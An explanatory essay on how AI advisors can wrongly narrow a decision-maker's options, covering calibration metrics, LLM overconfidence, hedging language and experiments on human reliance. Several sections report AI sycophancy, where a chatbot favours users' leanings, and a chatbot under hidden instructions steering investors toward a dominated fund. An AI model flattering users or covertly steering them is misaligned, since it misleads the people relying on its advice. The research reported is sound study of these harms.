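Here X is the claim and z stands for each possible state of something the model has to infer, such as whether a source is careful or careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the total implied by its own component estimates by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models did worse, particularly on claims that, like an only-option claim, are true only if all of their parts are. When Potash described the evidence for such claims in words instead of numbers, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were higher than its component estimates implied, by the equivalent of about 5 points near 50%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were lower by about 8.

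The manager can run a similar check by asking about each alternative in a fresh conversation, multiplying the answers, and comparing the product with the advisor's stated confidence in "only". A large gap is a warning, because in all seven of Potash's models, answers that disagreed more with their own parts also tended to be further from the truth. Part of that link is unavoidable, since two estimates that disagree can't both be right. A small gap is less informative, because a model can be consistent and wrong.

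### How to measure calibration

The multiplication also assumes that judgements the advisor makes with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Testing this requires checking many of its judgements. Suppose an advisor has called 20 options infeasible and engineers have since investigated all of them. The advisor was 90% confident about ten, of which seven were infeasible, and 60% confident about the other ten, of which six were.

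A *reliability curve* plots how often the advisor was right against how confident it was. This one has two points. Judgements made with 60% confidence were right 60% of the time, so they were perfectly calibrated. Those made with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, so they were overconfident.

The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the judgements:

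(10/20) × |0.9 − 0.7| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10.

The *Brier score* does not need groups. It takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squares:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² = (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.245.

A perfect Brier score is zero, and an advisor that always said 50% would score 0.25, so this advisor did barely better than that. Most of its score comes from the three judgements it got wrong at 90%, each of which adds 0.81 to the total before averaging. If the advisor had said 70% instead of 90%, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.225.

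Neither number is enough alone. If an advisor stated its overall success rate, 65%, as its confidence about all 20 options, its calibration error would be zero, but the manager couldn't tell which dismissals to question. The Brier score improves when an advisor is right more often, so it mixes calibration with accuracy. Researchers therefore often add a measure of *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The advisor in the example scores 0.55, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

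### What a model's "90%" is worth

Researchers have mostly measured calibration on exam questions, trivia and mathematics. The results below show when a stated percentage deserves trust, but they do not cover confidence that an option is infeasible.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. This gap grows when a claim depends on several judgements. If a model calls one option the only feasible one after rejecting five others, and is 88% confident in each independent rejection, the claim would seem to have a 53% chance of being true. If each rejection is right 79% of the time, the chance is actually 31%.

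The average combines the models' overconfidence on hard questions with their underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. To isolate it, Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from American life tables. The models put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was 9.6%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence changed with difficulty, but not by enough. An advisor with the same fault would be overconfident about an unusual retrofit and slightly underconfident that the law forbids an extension.

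The best models can do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four choices with 25% confidence each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, though a single volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Five models scored worse than guessing would, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest.

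Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, records how confident models are in their answers. On its leaderboard, two models each answer about 46% of the questions correctly, but one has a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. The models tested when the exam came out all had errors above 80 points. The questions are a harsh sample because the organisers accepted only those that several leading models had failed.

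*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a feasibility judgement, since the model had to predict whether it could do something. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, an impressive result, but its forecasts had implied about 54.

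| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

These rows give a reliability curve in numbers, and the forecasts were overconfident in every row. The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than forecasting 50% every time would have scored. The forecasts still sorted the problems fairly well, with a discrimination score of 0.714. A mathematician could sensibly have used them to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems would be solved.

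Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. Some of the overconfidence probably also comes from how the list was made, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will disproportionately keep those it overrated. The model was too sure that it could succeed, which is the opposite of wrongly judging something infeasible, and this error would make an advisor more likely to accept a bad option than to reject a good one. The study is therefore a reason for caution about percentages on hard questions in general, but only weak evidence about how advisors dismiss options.

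### What has changed since tuning harmed calibration

Studies of earlier chatbots found that tuning on human ratings made calibration worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such tuning distorted a model's internal probabilities. Michael and colleagues suggest this may happen because, if people prefer answers that sound sure, tuning rewards models for sounding sure. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that the percentages tuned models stated could be better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though they were still too high when researchers simply asked for a number.

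That history is a poor guide to the best current models. One change is that many now reason at length before they answer. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average against a true rate of 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

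Reasoning models also differ from chat models in other ways, such as size and training, so these comparisons do not isolate the cause. *ConfidenceBench* offers a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at the lowest level, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the highest, so some reasoning helped but adding more did not help further. Small models have improved less. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A manager who uses a free model on a phone may be getting advice from one of these small models.

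### Doubt in ordinary words

Advisors rarely give percentages unless someone asks. They write that a retrofit "would probably not meet the limit" or, more briefly, that it is "unworkable", and the manager has to work out how uncertain the judgement is.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such phrases have a stable meaning, even a private one. A model might use "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, and a reader could learn to allow for that if the model did so consistently. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they collected sentences with phrases such as "I think" and had the model answer each question several more times. They measured the model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of new answers that did not contradict it, and took the average confidence for each phrase as the phrase's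 meaning for that model.

A phrase's average confidence predicted the confidence behind new sentences fairly well within one set of questions, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the same averages had errors of 0.12 to 0.29. Most models seemed to rank phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

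So it may matter to the manager whether a dismissal carries a hedge, but the difference between "unlikely to work" and "probably won't work" deserves little thought. Even this conclusion has two limits. A model can repeat the same mistake in every answer, so consistent answers may still be wrong. And Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, so their results do not show how often an advisor hedges unprompted.

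*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read an estimate of accuracy from a model's internal computations. When they adjusted the model so that its stated confidence matched this estimate, its calibration error fell substantially. A model can therefore call an option "unworkable" without qualification even when its internal computations contain signs that the answer may be wrong.

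### What readers take from the wording

Readers can also miss doubt that a text expresses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high.

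With the models' usual explanations, people could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The explanations left out useful information, available in the models' internal probabilities, about which answers were doubtful.

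Longer explanations made this worse. In a second experiment, the researchers compared long explanations from GPT-3.5, typically 115 words, with short ones, typically 34. People trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than an answer alone, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A full paragraph on why the retrofit must fail may therefore persuade the manager more than a sentence would, without being any more likely to be true. An engineer might do better than these participants, most of whom lacked the knowledge to check the explanations.

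The same experiment tested hedging. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and each step up made people markedly more confident, with all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing responses, and nobody used an advisor that adjusted its own wording. The models are also old, but people's responses to "I am not sure" have probably changed less than the models have.

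In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's doubt helped people tell which of its answers to distrust, but they had no better answers to substitute. The answers they gave after reading the model's were no more accurate than when the wording didn't match.

General warnings are even less useful for identifying doubtful answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw warnings about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less than people who saw none. Their confidence in their own decisions about when to rely on a model stayed high and was not significantly different from the unwarned group's. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes may make the manager trust the advisor less without leading them to question the retrofit.

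### Saying where the doubt lies

An advisor that hedges everything is useless, as a sceptic could point out in arguing that a manager with a deadline needs a clear answer. If it attaches "this may be wrong" to every dismissal, it doesn't help the manager decide what to check. The same is true of the advisor that assigns 65% to all 20 options, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

But doubt is rarely spread evenly. Suppose the advisor is 99% sure that the extension is infeasible, 99% sure about the household filters and 70% sure about the retrofit. If these are the only alternatives and the judgements are independent, the only-option claim has a probability of

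0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69.

If a lawyer confirmed beyond doubt that the law forbids an extension, this figure would barely change. A conclusive test of the retrofit would either raise it to 0.98 or prove the claim false and give the town a second option. Since nearly all of the doubt worth resolving is about the retrofit, the advisor can state the other points bluntly.

Its answer could read: "The law rules out an extension and household filters. I doubt a retrofit would work, because I expect it to remove about 70% of the contaminant and you need 75%. A trial on your own water would settle it. I have not looked into other sources of water." The manager still gets a clear view of each option, and also learns which estimate the view depends on, how close that estimate is to the required 75% and how to check it. The last sentence of the answer deals with the options that no multiplication covers.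 Such an answer also addresses the problem in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where people learned that an answer was doubtful but had no way to find a better one.

None of these experiments tested advice in this form, and one gives a reason for caution. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people where an AI system's answer was uncertain. Marking individual words made people agree with the system more. Marking uncertain relations within the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the system's account of its own doubts. The manager might likewise test the retrofit, as advised, and never phone the neighbouring town. An advisor can reduce that risk by suggesting checks that involve someone else, such as asking an engineer who has worked on other towns' supplies what the list is missing.

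## What decision-makers do with AI advice

The claim that only one option is feasible harms the town only if the manager believes it. To find out how often that happens, researchers could describe the town's problem to several hundred managers, give half every feasible option and the other half an answer that names only the plant, and compare their decisions. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Existing studies measure how much advice shifts people's choices among options they can already see, how often people accept a wrong answer, and how their lists of options change when an AI system helps write them.

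Most participants were members of the public who took part online for a small payment. A few of the studies included MBA students and executives, but none included public officials. A manager may know the subject better, has more to lose and usually has colleagues to ask, so results from the public may not apply to managers.

### When the advisor takes the user's side

If an advisor tells people what they want to hear, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 1,510 American adults recruited online. Each person did ten of 30 tasks that social scientists often use, such as splitting money between savings and a fund, estimating a tax bill, or rating a public policy. In one task, people had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% chance that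 it would get lost.

After reading a task, people said whether they were leaning toward sending little or nothing, or toward sending a substantial amount. They then either decided at once or first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The suggested opening message told the AI which way they leaned. As the researchers had expected, the AI was sycophantic, and about 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning.

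Even so, the chats brought people closer together. Among those who decided without a chat, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting lowered the choices of people who leaned towards the higher option by 0.113 and raised the choices of the others by 0.103. The gap therefore changed by

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216,

or about a fifth of its original size. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence for any one task was usually weak. The only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

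Few experts predicted this result. Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% expected the AI to drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made respondents more likely to give that answer.

Sycophancy could still influence the participants. In a third condition, the researchers told the AI to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%. The two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chat. Current products do not seem to go that far. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, all were less sycophantic than this version, and sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024. People also rated the more sycophantic version slightly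 less useful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the agreeable advisor, but the alternative was an advisor that condemned them.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take information from the advice and allow for its slant. A simplified version of their model needs one line of arithmetic. Suppose the advisor's honest estimate of the best choice is s, and it adds b in the direction of the user's leaning. A user who expects a slant of e subtracts it and ends up at

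s + b − e.

If people have used chatbots enough to know how much they flatter, they expect the right amount of slant and can correct for it to recover the honest estimate. The more sycophantic version slanted its advice more than people were used to, so they corrected for only part of the slant. People who rarely use AI tools would expect too little slant, and consistent with this, the chats brought their choices together less than those of more frequent users.

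Other results fit this account, though most are correlations. Choices converged more in conversations where the AI stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Choices did not converge more in longer chats, which counts against the idea that they converged simply because people thought for longer.

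The account does not fully cover the water manager's case. A manager who expects flattery can discount the advisor's praise for the plant, but that won't reveal the option of using the neighbour's water if the advisor never mentions it. The experiment could not detect this kind of loss, because participants knew both directions before the chat began and had the same choices afterwards.

Convergence can even be a sign of narrowing. If half of a group of managers lean towards the plant and half towards the retrofit, and an advisor persuades all of them to build the plant, their choices converge completely. The gain in accuracy suggests that something better than narrowing happened in the tasks with a correct answer, but most of the 30 tasks have none. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, as in politics or personal conflicts.

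### When the advisor takes a side of its own

An advisor can also favour one option whatever the user thinks. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured the effect of this on a choice with a provably better answer. They had members of the public decide how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. Participants then chose between two funds that followed the same fictional stock index. One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

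For someone who invests x each period, the final values are

(x − 2) × 0.91 × growth and (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth.

Growth is the same in both funds, so it can't affect which is better. The two are equal when x is about 66.7. Below that, the first fund always pays more, and above it the second does. The worse fund is therefore a dominated option.

Among investors with no advisor, 63.7% picked the better of two funds. Other investors could consult an advisor that had instructions, or a cash incentive, to promote whichever fund the researchers had picked at random. The table shows the share of these investors who chose the better fund.

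| Advisor | Advisor promotes the better fund | Advisor promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisor by profession | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It was more persuasive than members of the public in both cases. Its lead over the professionals was smaller and less certain, partly because only 200 investors consulted one.

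The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, could give good advice. When the researchers asked it which fund was better without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. But the investors did not know about its instructions, and most sent it a single message before they decided.

Chatbot advice also misled investors who would have done well alone. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But luck may partly explain the high score without advice. People who looked for the lower percentage fee would have chosen correctly at these amounts without understanding why, and a chatbot could easily have talked them out of it with a confident argument.

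Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. They learned that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. In the arithmetic above, they knew that b was not zero but did not know its sign, so they could not subtract it. Naming the product the bank wants to sell may not help either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly labelling sponsored products did not significantly weaken a chatbot's ability to steer people towards them.

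The two experiments are fairly easy to reconcile, because in the first the AI followed each person's own leaning, which people could foresee and allow for, while in the second it followed a hidden instruction. The Bayreuth chatbot moved many people away from the better fund even though they could compare both funds and their fees. Mentioning the retrofit somewhere in the answer is therefore unlikely to be enough to protect a manager.

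### Following a wrong answer

People relied too readily on automated systems long before chatbots. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s as *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A pilot may act on a wrong instruction from the system, or may miss a fault because the system raised no alarm. The first resembles believing an advisor that wrongly rules out the retrofit. The second is closer to never thinking of the new well because the advisor did not mention it. Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested the first kind of mistake.

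Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, about two-thirds of the 359 people tested in a university laboratory could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly set GPT-4o to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

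People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the AI's correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it as one input.

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. People also chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly when they were stuck. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 31.5% when it was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right, including puzzles for which they never opened it.

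Averaging those last two figures gives about 51%, so people with an advisor that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people with none. But they rarely noticed which answers to reject, and their confidence didn't help them do so. People with access to the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, against 65.3% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they met more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people become less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for being accurate. This matters for the manager, because recognizing that they don't know whether a retrofit would work would lead them to call an engineer.

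Each of these puzzles had a single right answer that a careful person could work out in a minute. The results therefore help show whether people accept a false statement, such as a wrong claim that an option is infeasible. They provide little evidence about whether people notice that a list is incomplete. They may also understate the problem in one respect, because nobody can check a claim about filters in an old building by reasoning alone.

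### Longer lists with fewer kinds of option

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial at the business school INSEAD, directly examined the options people consider. Its 305 participants were MBA students, who have more business training than the general public but were working on a class exercise. *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) appears to be the trial's registered plan. Students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify the causes, list every strategic option they could see, and choose the best. One group would work alone, another would use a language model for both the causes and the options, and a third would use it only for the options.

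*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that students listed more alternatives with help from an AI model, but that those who also used it to define the problem had less strategic focus. Students who used it only after defining the problem did not show this drop. The registered plan was for two people who did not know which group a student was in to sort the options into strategic and operational ones. If the researchers kept that measure, the students who used the model to define the problem listed more options, but a smaller share of them would change the company's direction.

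The researchers suggest that a statement of the problem acts as an anchor, determining which kinds of solution seem relevant and keeping the later search close to them. The same could happen with the town's water. If the advisor describes the problem as "how to remove the contaminant", the manager may get a dozen options, all of them filters and plant designs. The list would leave out buying the neighbour's water and blending in water from a new well because neither removes the contaminant, though both are ways to supply water that meets the limit.

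This is the closest any of the experiments comes to showing that AI help narrows what people consider. However, the researchers proposed the anchoring explanation after seeing the results, and the trial did not establish whether the missing options would have been better.

A wider view of a problem does not guarantee a better decision. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people predicted which of two start-ups would be more successful, some with a language model and some under time pressure. Using the model changed how they pictured the problem but did not significantly affect the accuracy of their predictions. It also gave them more information than they could handle and made the analysis feel less like their own. A manager who feels little ownership of a list of options may be less inclined to question it, although the experiment did not test this.

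### Which advisor people choose to ask

In most experiments the researchers choose the advisor, but in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 members of the public choose among three AI advisors. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

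Suppose the questionnaire shows that someone cares more about other people than about achievement. The first advisor tells them to go to the party because going shows they care about their friend. The second also tells them to go, but because keeping the commitment would strengthen their reputation. The third tells them to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not wearing oneself out. The first advisor's advice matches both the person's values and the decision those values seem to favour, the second's matches only the decision, and the third's only the values.

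People most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. This suggests that people don't always want an advisor to agree with them. A manager who cares most about low bills might welcome an argument for the retrofit based on keeping them low, even while leaning towards the plant.

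The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks. Participants were also more reluctant to use any of the advisors when the advisor would do more for them. They turned down all three 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

Park and colleagues did not ask people what they would have done, so the "opposite" decision was opposite only to the one the questionnaire implied. Some people may have picked the third advisor because they agreed with it. They also recorded which advisor people wanted to ask, not whether they followed the advice. The study therefore shows that some people are open to a second option, but not that seeing one changes their decision.

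### Executives and clinicians

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. The researchers showed them a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half of the group then consulted ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the forecast with one another.

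The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their predictions got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their predictions improved. The researchers attribute the difference to the authoritative voice and detail of ChatGPT's answers and to the absence of colleagues who could challenge them.

The accuracy result is limited because every forecast concerned the shares of a single company, and whether an optimistic forecast proves accurate depends on what the market does next. The rise in confidence does not depend on the market. There is also independent evidence that the optimism could have come from a language model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts overstate how far past trends in share prices will continue. The forecasts were also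 too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

The experiment bears on over-reliance and confidence, not on narrowing, because a share price forecast involves no list of options. It suggests that experience does not make people immune, and that discussion with colleagues may have an effect that a conversation with a chatbot does not.

Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) comes closer to the question of options, but it is a case study without a comparison group. It describes several ways of using ChatGPT in the meetings of a real executive team. One list of suggestions included woollen blankets, which the executives had already discussed. In another trial, ChatGPT answered the team's questions after the meeting, for example about ways to enter the American market. The authors either guided it through a long conversation or just passed on the questions. They concluded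 that AI could enrich the discussion, but only if the managers engaged actively with it.

Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. It found that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI system's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. If planning works the same way, a manager who has relied on an AI advisor for years might be slower to notice that a list of options lacks the obvious alternative. This is a guess, because finding an abnormality in an image is a very different task from thinking of a new water source.

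### Warnings and training

The cheapest way to reduce over-reliance would be to warn people, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered labels for some chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on 2,610 members of the public. Everyone discussed a conflict from their own life with the agreeable chatbot from Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment. Some saw no label. For the others, a banner above the chat carried one of three messages:

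- the chatbot is AI, not human;
- it is AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong;
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, but these effects were small, at under 0.2 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or put things right.

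The warnings may have had a small benefit that the experiment did not detect, but they almost certainly did not have a large one. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. The best estimates are that the two stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the data are also compatible with reductions of about 0.2, which would exceed that threshold.

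Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's opinion of the chatbot, while the chatbot affects their feelings. The warnings did not make people feel any less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that a bias exists but assume it affects others. The manager would also not know what to look for from a banner saying that an advisor may leave out alternatives.

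Short training courses have not done well either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a brief lesson in AI literacy did not stop people from relying on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In research by Boston Consulting Group, which McGlauflin (2023) reported in Fortune, people who had spent 30 minutes learning how to write prompts and what the system could not do performed worse on a business problem than people without the training. The explanation given was overconfidence. Longer practice with newer systems might have different results, since both lessons were short and the second study dates from ChatGPT's first year.

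### Reasons to check

Incentives and feedback have worked better than warnings. In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Those in this group who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for chatbot users in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

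The protection was far from complete. Even with the rewards and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they had to do without it. A water manager cannot get this kind of feedback, because the town will build one plant and nobody will learn how the retrofit would have turned out. Shaw and Nave combined the rewards with the feedback, so their experiment cannot show whether money alone would have helped.

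In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72.3%) as without one (74.6%), even though the limit made people much less accurate when they worked without the chatbot. Giving a manager another week will therefore not help much unless something prompts the manager to use it to check the advice. A rule could do this, for example by requiring a named engineer to confirm that each option marked infeasible really is infeasible before the council votes. This would force some reflection, although none of these experiments tested such a rule.

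### Deciding first, or listing first

A common suggestion is that people should form their own view before they ask an AI system. This is hard to judge from these experiments, which rarely compare people who did so with people who didn't. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the executives in the Nvidia experiment all began with a private forecast, and those who then used ChatGPT still became overconfident. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants all stated a leaning first, and the advice helped them somewhat. Forming a view first is not enough to prevent over-reliance, but it may reduce it.

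A manager who has already settled on the plant is likely to mention it, which gives a sycophantic advisor something to agree with. In the INSEAD study, students who worked out the problem themselves and used the model only to find options got a longer list without losing strategic focus. This suggests it would be safer for the manager to write down the goal, the hard limits and every option that comes to mind, and then ask the advisor without naming a favourite. If the retrofit is on the manager's list but not in the answer, the manager knows to ask why.

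A list written in advance can't reveal an option that neither the manager nor the advisor has thought of, but a framework can help people find one. *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, another INSEAD paper, reports four randomised experiments with 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. This is unusually good evidence about real decision-makers, though it concerns how people find options themselves, not how they use AI advice. Frameworks led participants to consider a broader range of alternatives and to structure them better. According to the paper, frameworks do this by showing the separate dimensions of a choice and helping people combine them into mutually exclusive alternatives.

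For the water manager, one dimension is where the water comes from and another is what the town does to it:

| Source of the water | Build a new plant | Retrofit the old plant | Blend with existing supply | No further treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present source | New plant | Retrofit | – | Breaks the limit |
| Neighbouring town | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Possible | Buy clean water |
| New well | To be checked | To be checked | New well | To be checked |

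The grid takes a few minutes to draw and requires no engineering knowledge. An advisor that recommends the plant and dismisses the retrofit has addressed two cells in the top row. The manager can see that it has not addressed the other two rows, and can ask about each by name.

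## When a single recommendation is the right advice

Suppose the neighbouring town's water contains the same contaminant, a test bore for the new well comes up dry, and no filter that fits the old plant removes enough of it. The new plant is then the town's only feasible option, and the advisor should tell the manager so. If the advisor listed three alternatives to look balanced, the council might spend months on one that cannot work.

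Even when several options are feasible, there is a good case for showing fewer. Comparing options takes time, and a better-informed advisor can discard bad ones faster than the decision-maker can. Dropping a dominated option does no harm, whatever the decision-maker's priorities, as long as the option that beats it stays available. There is also experimental evidence for going further, from a study in which people did better when software took options away from them.

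### Software that removes options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system for tasks in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. An AI agent trained on the task scores every possible action. The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the person may choose only from actions that score close to the best. An action a is in the set if

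q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where q(a) is its rescaled score, W is a small random boost, and ε sets how far behind the best an action may fall. The best action is always in the set. If four actions score 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, then, ignoring the boost, setting ε to 0.1 leaves the first two. With ε at 1 the person can take any action, and with ε at 0 there is usually nothing left but the agent's favourite.

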